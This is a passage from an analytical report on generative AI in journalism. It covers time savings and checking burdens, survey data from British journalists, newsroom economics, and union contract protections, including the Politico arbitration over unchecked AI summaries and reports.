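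*Dagbladet*'s method is quick, but it finds errors only where the two systems disagree. If each system got one party position in ten wrong and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on one position in a hundred. The real figure is probably higher, because a vaguely worded party programme can mislead both in the same way.

The NRK quiz maker was the most experienced of those interviewed and used AI the least. He found that correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work himself, which is similar to the complaint of the German reporters who said that checking doubles the work. NRK had already added more parties and questions to the quiz because it expected AI to speed things up. When it didn't, he was left with "an insane amount of work".

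His experience also casts doubt on the time savings elsewhere. TV2's manager said the quiz had taken less time than in earlier years, but that was partly because nobody did some of the checking. If the intern had looked up every answer, the quiz might have taken almost as long as before.

A better example of time saved is *Dagbladet*'s software, which drafts "quotation stories", short items based on other outlets' reporting, in seconds. The journalist who made the quiz said he now spent much less time on such stories and more on his own projects. A reporter can check one of these drafts against a single article, whereas checking a quiz means going back to long programmes from many parties. AI probably saves the most time when the person checking its output already has the correct information at hand.

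Cutting staff would make checking worse. The economics journalist caught the slanted phrase because they knew the subject and had time to read a colleague's quiz. If a publisher uses the saved hours to cut jobs or assign more stories to the same people, fewer colleagues will have that time. Some may also use AI to do the checking. The *Dagbladet* journalist did not know whether the colleagues who checked his quiz had used it. If they had, the same software could have made a mistake and then failed to catch it.

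The "Catch-22" of the title is that newsrooms rely on human expertise to catch AI's errors, but may lose that expertise by using AI heavily. Thirteen interviews over ten months cannot show that journalists' skills have declined. The point about time is easier to accept, because journalists who have been laid off cannot check drafts. Whether AI keeps saving time therefore depends partly on what management does with the hours it saves.

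### British journalists who use AI most

The Reuters Institute surveyed 1,004 UK journalists between 29 August and 4 November 2024. The sample is broadly representative, though somewhat older and more male than the occupation, and it includes only about one in 18 of the journalists selected for an invitation. The survey covered older kinds of automation as well as generative AI. 56% of respondents said they used AI every week for at least one of 31 listed tasks, and 16% said they had never used it for any of them.

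| Task | Journalists using AI for it at least monthly |
|---|---|
| Transcription or captioning | 49% |
| Translation | 33% |
| Grammar checking or copy-editing | 30% |
| Story research | 22% |
| Brainstorming | 16% |
| Headlines and other parts of articles | 16% |
| Fact-checking and assessing sources | 12% |
| First drafts of articles | 10% |
| Generating still images | 6% |
| Generating audio | 4% |
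| Generating video | 2% |

While 62% saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, only 15% saw it as a large or very large opportunity. Among daily users, 48% saw a large threat and 45% a large opportunity.

In the survey, journalists also said whether they worked too often, too rarely or about the right amount on low-level tasks, such as transcribing and cleaning data, and on complex and creative tasks, such as investigations and in-depth interviews. The next table groups them by how often they said they used AI in general. Fewer journalists reported daily use when asked this general question than when asked about the list of tasks.

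| AI use | Journalists | Low-level tasks too often | Creative tasks too rarely | Creative tasks about right | Creative tasks too often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 293 | 37% | 29% | 66% | 6% |
| Less than monthly | 130 | 36% | 33% | 55% | 11% |
| 1–3 times a month | 134 | 48% | 36% | 54% | 9% |
| 1–4 times a week | 201 | 50% | 29% | 56% | 15% |
| Daily | 96 | 59% | 31% | 55% | 13% |

Daily users were much more likely than non-users to say they did too many chores. The 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 96 daily users.

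Non-users were the most satisfied with how much creative work they did, at 66%. Most of the gap between them and daily users comes from people who said they did too much of it. Daily users were hardly more likely than non-users to say they did too little (31% against 29%). The survey therefore gives no sign that AI had freed frequent users for the work they wanted, but it does not show that AI had taken such work away either.

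Ponsford (2025), in *Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed*, wrote that the heaviest users seemed to enjoy their jobs the least. That goes too far, since these questions were about how people spent their time, not enjoyment. Neil Thurman, who co-wrote the survey report, told Ponsford more cautiously that AI may be "adding chores, as well as removing them".

A one-time survey cannot show whether AI use or the chores came first. Suppose one reporter had ten hours of chores a week, started using AI to cope, and now has seven. Another had four hours until her editor introduced AI, and now has seven because she has to check its output. Both report that they use AI daily and do too many chores, although AI helped the first and burdened the second. A third reporter has always had four hours of chores and never saw a reason to try AI. Comparing the first reporter with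 the third makes AI look harmful, even though it cut the first reporter's chores by three hours.

Asking the same people before and after they started using AI would help to separate these cases. Asking how many hours they spend on tasks would also help, because someone who knows that software could do a task may lose patience with doing it by hand.

The survey is evidence against the claim that AI had already solved the problem of drudgery by late 2024. It is weaker evidence about the present, because only a tenth of the journalists were then using AI for first drafts at least once a month.

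### Where saved time goes

Most Danish chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. The share was 80% in Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 paper and 85% in their 2026 version. In the 2025 paper, a quarter said they did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took extra breaks or leisure.

For a journalist, "other tasks" could mean an interview, another press release, or managing the AI itself. About 17% of users in the 2025 paper had new workloads because of chatbots, and on average 59% of the new tasks people described involved managing or overseeing AI. Some of this work fell on people who never used a chatbot. An editor, for example, might have to check colleagues' AI drafts.

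South Korean workers, unlike the Danes, seem to have taken most of the time AI saved them as leisure on the job. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, used a representative survey and found that AI cut working time by 3.8%, and that the time people saved was almost unrelated to any change in their output. Danish workers may have been less willing to admit to taking leisure at work, or their workplaces may leave less room for it.

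A reporter who spends a spare half-hour on a coffee break does no extra reporting, but she may have a better day. The argument for recalibration leaves out this possibility, and after years of layoffs some journalists might prefer the break to another assignment.

### Ten reporters and fifty hours

Suppose ten reporters each work 40 hours a week. AI saves each of them eight hours of transcribing and drafting, but checking its output takes three, so each gains five hours and the group gains 50. That is far more than the roughly 11 hours the group would gain at the Danish average.

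| Management's choice | What happens to the 50 hours |
|---|---|
| More reporting | Each reporter gets five more hours a week for calls, visits and documents, and the number of stories stays the same |
| More stories | At five hours a story, including checking, the paper publishes ten more a week |
| Fewer posts | The paper cuts one reporter (40 hours), and the other nine do the same work with about an hour a week each to spare |

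The reporters use the same software and save the same amount of time in all three cases. Only the first gives them what the German local journalists hoped for. The second may include extra reporting, since someone has to gather the facts for the ten stories, but it also adds ten rounds of drafting and checking.

Even the first choice takes some organising. Five hours saved a week is an hour a day, and it may come as ten minutes after one transcript and fifteen after another, which is too little time at once to visit a farm. An editor would have to combine these short gaps into a free afternoon and keep it free when news broke.

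The result also depends heavily on how long checking takes. If each reporter spends six hours a week on it instead of three, the total gain falls from 50 hours to 20. A paper that had kept all ten reporters would still be slightly better off, but one that had already cut a post would be 20 hours short, or more than two hours a week for each remaining reporter. Those reporters are likely to check less, because readers would notice a missing story sooner than they would notice that a fact hadn't been checked.

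### Why an employer would choose reporting

Cutting the post is the safest choice financially. It saves $62,200 a year at the median American journalist's pay, and the saving starts immediately.

How much extra stories earn depends on traffic. Ten more a week, or 520 a year, would bring in $10,400 if each drew 2,000 views and advertisers paid $10 per thousand views. For the extra stories to earn as much as the salary, each would need about 12,000 views. That is a lot to expect for local news when search engines are sending fewer readers and rivals with the same software can also publish more.

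Extra reporting has to attract subscribers or keep existing ones from leaving. At $120 a year each, a paper needs about 520 of them to match the $62,200, or roughly one in twenty if it has 10,000 subscribers. A very good investigation might attract or keep that many, but the editor won't know beforehand which one will, and the paper will bear the cost long before it receives the subscription money.

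The strongest commercial reason to choose reporting is that AI makes other kinds of news cheap to produce. *Dagbladet*'s quotation stories were often its most-read stories of the day, but any competitor with a similar tool can write up the same *Daily Mail* article in seconds. If a neighbour has spoken to only one reporter, competitors cannot use the interview until it is published, though they and their chatbots can then summarise it for free.

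News has long had the problem that reporting can be worth much more to a town than it earns for the publisher. If a reporter stops a council from wasting £1 million, every taxpayer in the town benefits, including those who never bought the paper. McClatchy cut reporters after concluding that too few subscribers cared about its local reporting. Public broadcasters and charities have more reason to fund such work because their purpose is to serve the public, but the BBC's planned job cuts show that they run short of money too.

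Managers may also fail to notice where the saved time goes. *VG* regularly measured how many of its journalists used AI. The share reached a record 60% during the election, and *VG* was aiming for 80%. A newsroom could reach that target without its journalists spending more time with sources. An employer that wanted the saved hours to go to reporting would need to count them and allow for them when setting story quotas. One of the Danish companies in Holsbo and colleagues' study planned instead to double its required output.

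### What readers say and what they pay for

Readers say they dislike the idea of AI-made news. The Reuters Institute reports that in 2025, 44% of the British public expected generative AI to make their experience of the news media worse, and 12% expected it to make that experience better. Across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States, 81% did not support AI-generated presenters or authors. But "did not support" can include people with no strong opinion, and disliking an AI presenter is different from objecting to software that tidies a reporter's notes.

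Readers' behaviour is more mixed. They clicked on *Dagbladet*'s AI-drafted stories and put about 100,000 questions to a chatbot that *VG* offered during the 2024 American election. But *VG* removed a later, general chatbot in March 2026 because too few people used it. Readers seem to judge these products largely by whether they are useful at the time.

Clicking is free, so clicks are weak evidence of what people would buy. The automated house-sale texts at *Adresseavisen* are better evidence because they sold subscriptions. Those buyers presumably wanted to know what their neighbours' house sold for and did not care who wrote the text. They might not have paid for an automated account of a murder trial.

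Willingness to pay for human reporting is harder to establish, because people can say yes in a survey without having to pay. Suppose 30% of a paper's 10,000 subscribers say they would pay $2 a month more to keep its reporting human. If all 3,000 did, the paper would get $72,000 a year, enough for a reporter's salary. If only one in ten of them did, it would get $7,200, enough for about six weeks, and an editor who had hired a reporter because of the survey would have to let them go.

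McClatchy's falling revenue does not settle the question either. A chain could test it more fairly by randomly choosing half of its towns, giving reporters there an extra day a week in the field for a year, and comparing subscription cancellations with those in the other towns.

Readers can only pay for human work if they can recognise it. At the start of 2025 all four Norwegian newsrooms required clear labels on material made with AI. By the election their labelling had become less consistent, and none of the quizzes carried a label, though most of their makers had used AI extensively. *Dagbladet*'s manager said AI was now involved in too many parts of the writing process to label, while NRK's manager had noticed that readers became sceptical when told AI had been used. Omitting labels may avoid that scepticism, but it also makes it harder for a publisher that pays for human reporting to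 charge more for it.

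## Union contracts: who decides which tasks are reassigned

Management normally decides which tasks go to software and what staff do with the time they save, but a union contract can limit that power. This matters to the argument for recalibration because the same change of tasks can either increase or reduce a journalist's control over her work.

Suppose two reporters each have ten council stories a month sent to an AI rewrite desk. One chooses which stories to send, while the other's editor sends every routine story. The two lists might be identical, but only the first reporter can keep a story back because the vote looked odd or because she wants to write it. In the job characteristics model, she gains autonomy and her colleague loses it.

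A contract that gives the union a say doesn't necessarily give each member a choice. At Politico, an American political news site, journalists need approval from a supervisor or the executive editor to use a new AI tool, according to the contract published by the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024). The union can challenge the company's tools, but a reporter cannot freely craft her own job with AI.

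### What each clause can and cannot prevent

An advance notice clause requires the publisher to tell the union about a new tool before introducing it. Politico must give 60 days' notice of AI that will "materially and substantively impact" members' duties. In that time journalists can try the tool, look for faults and prepare demands. They cannot stop it, and the publisher is the first to decide whether the effect on their duties is large enough to require notice.

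When Politico gives its union the required 60 days' notice of a new AI tool, the union can bargain over effects such as training, workloads or severance, but not over whether the company adopts the tool. If the 60 days pass without agreement, Politico may go ahead with its final proposal. In *Skagit News Workers settle for deal*, Fletcher (2026) reports that journalists at three newspapers in Skagit County, Washington, won a similar right in September 2026 after ten months of talks and a three-day strike. Their employer can still change its AI rules at any time. Cameron Martinez, a reporter there, called the deal "a good compromise" but had hoped for something more solid.

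Effects bargaining is also the obvious place for a union to negotiate how journalists use the hours that software saves. The union could ask the publisher to hold story quotas steady for a year after introducing a drafting tool, so that the time goes to reporting. None of the reported terms of the contracts discussed here includes such a promise.

A human oversight clause requires a person to supervise what the software does. It can rule out some products, such as text generated when a reader requests it, because nobody can check that text in advance. But the AI article in Politico's union contract does not define oversight, which could mean reading every line or glancing at a sample. The clause may also protect jobs while making them duller, because someone has to check the software's output.

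Limits on replacing staff vary the most. Politico promised not to lay off established employees because of AI until April 2025, 15 months into its contract. Since then it has only had to "seek" to make AI-related cuts by attrition, leaving posts empty when people go. That protects current staff but leaves fewer openings for newcomers. Anyone the company does lay off because of AI gets ten extra weeks of severance, retraining where practicable, and preference for rehiring for nine months. The extra severance is a weak deterrent, since the company recovers it after ten weeks of not paying the salary.

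*The New Republic*, an American magazine, has agreed to stronger terms. MediaPost's *'The New Republic' Staff Approves 3-Year Contract* reports that management may not use AI to do union members' work or to fill their vacant posts. The magazine could still leave a post empty and do without the work. The exact wording matters, as it did with "directly" in McClatchy's Sacramento contract. MediaPost's *Contract Deal Is Reached, Walkouts Averted At 6 Gannett Titles* reports that six papers owned by the Gannett chain in New Jersey and New York negotiated a guarantee that AI would be "supplementary to local news reporting and not a replacement for it". This seems to protect reporting as an activity more clearly than it protects a sub-editor.

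The right to withhold a byline lets a journalist keep her name off an article. At Politico, the company may not use a byline over an employee's protest. Withholding her byline protects the journalist's reputation and can embarrass the publisher, but the article still appears. She also loses credit for her reporting, which does the most harm to journalists early in their careers.

### The Politico arbitration

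Politico's contract bans strikes while it is in force, so when the union objected to two AI products, it went to arbitration.

The first product, Live Summaries, published AI-written accounts of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn. Politico displayed them prominently on its homepage without human editing. According to the union's complaint, reported by Talking Biz News, one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. Politico removed the errors quietly, without following its usual correction process.

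The second tool, Report-Builder, launched in March 2025, according to TokenRing (2025), for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's expensive service for professionals. A subscriber asked about a topic, and the software wrote a report of about 500 words with a headline and citations to journalists' articles. No editor saw the report. Staff tested the tool by asking what the nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild" and "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" were lobbying Congress about, and it gave plausible answers involving data privacy for the weavers and untaxed tips for the plumbers. *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) also describes a report that referred to the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022, after Politico broke the news that it would.

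The abortion error is more damaging than the invented lobby groups because it came up on an ordinary subject, whereas few subscribers would ask about left-handed plumbers. Politico's product team later corrected the abortion error.

The company said that subscribers had asked for customised summaries, that the tool was still being tested, and that it worked more like a search engine than a replacement for journalists. When asked at the hearing in July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz said he would not publish some of the faulty reports as articles, because the information did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply, since engineers had built the tool and it sat "outside the newsroom" (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*).

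The contract requires human oversight when AI assists with "newsgathering", and management also argued that Live Summaries were not newsgathering. This defence has some merit, because newsgathering usually means finding things out, and Report-Builder only reworked what reporters had already found. But the contract's examples of newsgathering include the "organization" and "recording" of information, which describes both products fairly well. The reports also cited journalists by name, and subscribers might well blame those journalists for the mistakes.

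On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union on both products. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that he found Politico had given no proper notice, had offered no chance to bargain, and had let both products run without human oversight. He reasoned that AI was "the clear winner" if the goal was speed at the cost of accuracy, but that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match people if accuracy and accountability were the baseline. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* adds that he called some of Report-Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd". The finding on oversight implies that he rejected management's narrow reading of newsgathering.

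The notice clause alone would have given the union much less. If Politico had given notice on 20 June 2024 and bargained in good faith, it could have launched Live Summaries at the convention on 19 August even if the union had objected throughout. The oversight clause would still have required a person to supervise the summaries, however accurate the software was.

Politico's leaders said they respected the decision, in a statement reproduced by Ponsford (2025) in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*. After months of further talks, the company agreed in 2026 to close Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The announcement does not explain why Politico chose to close Report-Builder instead of adding editors, but the cost of checking its reports may have been one reason.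 If subscribers asked for 200 reports a day and each took 15 minutes to check, the company would need 50 hours of editing a day, or six to seven full-time editors. Subscribers would also have to wait for reports that were supposed to be instant.

The union calls the ruling an important precedent. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive, but it interprets one contract and does not bind them. A union whose contract has a notice clause but no oversight clause could win a similar case, and management could still bring back the same tool 60 days later.

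The remedy also came late. The union filed its first grievance in August 2024 and reached the final agreement about 21 months later, well over halfway through a three-year contract. Such a delay is tolerable in a dispute about a product, but much less so in one about someone's salary. According to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Oxford University Press Workers Win Historic Offshoring Case*, Oxford University Press laid off 13 workers in 2024, in a dispute over offshoring rather than AI, and it took until September 2026 for an arbitrator to rule that the press had broken their contract.

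Winning did not guarantee that Politico's newsroom would stay the same size, either. In December 2025 the NewsGuild said the union represented over 270 journalists, and in its 2026 announcement it said over 225. It did not explain the difference either time, so there is no reason to blame AI for it.

### Philadelphia and Ohio

Staff at *The Philadelphia Inquirer* approved a three-year contract in October 2026 by 156 votes to 4. Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails* lists the main terms. The *Inquirer* may not use realistic AI-generated images or video for editorial purposes, or use AI to mimic employees without their consent. Employees can take their names off AI-generated content. Union members must also take part in developing, training and maintaining AI tools, and in creating or verifying what the tools produce.

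The last term goes further than Politico's contract, because it gives staff a role while a tool is being built. A few journalists could then do some of the varied work that developers enjoyed in Olsen's Norwegian study. The others may mainly do verification, which would keep them involved in the process but wouldn't make their work interesting.

The contract's duty to verify AI-generated content might not have prevented the *Inquirer* from publishing its syndicated reading list of non-existent books, because the duty helps only if somebody at the paper knows that the content is AI-generated. The members also made concessions, including a rise in their healthcare costs, the first in 20 years, according to Perez-Castells (2026), in *Philadelphia Inquirer employees secure new union contract with raises and AI protections*.

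The journalists at the two Ohio papers who withheld their bylines that month were fighting a tool already in use. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, had added a chatbot named DeeperDive to the papers' websites to summarise their coverage. The NewsGuild announced that, for 14 days from 28 October, a period that included the November election, the journalists would keep their names off stories featuring the chatbot. They demanded that the company pause DeeperDive and follow its own policy, which requires a person to check AI content before publication.

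That demand shows the weakness of relying on a company policy, which a publisher can usually rewrite. The Ohio journalists had to use their names as leverage, whereas Politico's journalists could ask an arbitrator to enforce human oversight because it was in their contract.

The protest had a practical point too. In one October incident at the company's papers, DeeperDive replaced a murder suspect's name with the name of the reporter covering the case. If the software took the name from the byline, removing the byline would have prevented that mistake, but the software could still have wrongly named someone else.

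### Laws in Europe and a New York bill

Some laws give staff a say without a union having to negotiate for it. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires employers to inform the works council, a body elected by employees, about plans to use AI and to discuss the effects on their work. The council's power to block a system is narrower and mostly concerns software that could monitor employees. To protect editorial freedom, the Act also restricts these rights at companies that report news or publish opinion, so a newspaper's works council may have less power over AI than one at a car factory.

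The European Union's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. This exemption gives publishers a reason to keep a person checking articles, but not to keep the people who used to write them.

In Britain, the NUJ, a journalists' union, has secured a recognition agreement at Politico after months of negotiations and an arbitration. Recognition means the company accepts the union as a bargaining partner, but the union would still have to negotiate any terms on AI.

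In early 2026, New York legislators proposed the FAIR News Act, which is closer to the American contracts. It would require publishers to label AI-written news, have a person review it before publication and tell staff how they use AI. It would also restrict dismissals and pay cuts caused by generative AI. Such a law could protect journalists who have no union, but, as at McClatchy, it would be hard to prove that AI caused a particular dismissal.

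### The employers' case against waiting

Publishers argue that they cannot move slowly. Politico's leaders told staff after the ruling that technology companies were competing for their readers' attention and that "we must adapt quickly". A local paper with falling revenue could add that every month of talks uses up money it needs to survive.

A notice period costs a newspaper little. If a tool let it do without one journalist at the American median salary of $62,200, waiting 60 days would cost about $10,200. Negotiating a first contract can take far longer, and American employers generally may not change working conditions on their own during the talks. Journalists at three Gannett newspapers in New Jersey began bargaining in January 2022 and needed more than three years to reach a deal, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at three Gannett newspapers in NJ win contract deals*.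 If that rule delayed the same tool for three years, the newspaper would forgo $186,600 in savings.

Bargaining need not be slow, and either side can delay it. The *Centre Daily Times* staff ratified a contract with AI protections less than four months after forming their union, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation, partly because they could build on what earlier unions had won. Politico acted hastily, then spent more than a year defending two products that it ended up dropping.

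Employers have a better argument against limits on replacing staff, because a ban can remove a saving altogether. If a paper had to cut two posts to stay open, a union that blocked the cuts would cause everyone to lose their jobs. But the savings measured so far are too small to rescue many papers. Danish chatbot users reported in late 2024 that they saved 2.8% of their working hours, which in a newsroom of 20 would amount to little more than half a post. AI agents may save much more, which would strengthen the publisher's case for flexibility and give staff more reason to want protection. A union could reasonably agree to an exception if the publisher showed it the accounts, and a notice period would give the union time to read them.

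Publishers also say the tools benefit staff. A negotiator for McClatchy told the Sacramento union that the company's rewriting tool would let journalists spend more time on original reporting, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). A company that believes this could guarantee a specific number of hours for original reporting in the contract.

### Journalists without a clause

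Most journalists cannot use any of these clauses. About one in six of those employed at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, and another 41% said they would join if they could, according to a Pew survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review. Union members' contracts may also predate generative AI. In many other countries, too, most journalists have no agreement on AI. Without one, a reporter who objects to a tool has to persuade her editor or find another job.

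Nearly all freelancers are in the same position. Politico's contract covers full-time and regular part-time staff. It leaves out temporary employees and explicitly lets the company buy articles from freelancers, without promising to keep buying them. If Politico started using software to write a freelancer's monthly column, the union might be entitled to notice, but the freelancer would have no right under the contract to notice, severance or retraining.
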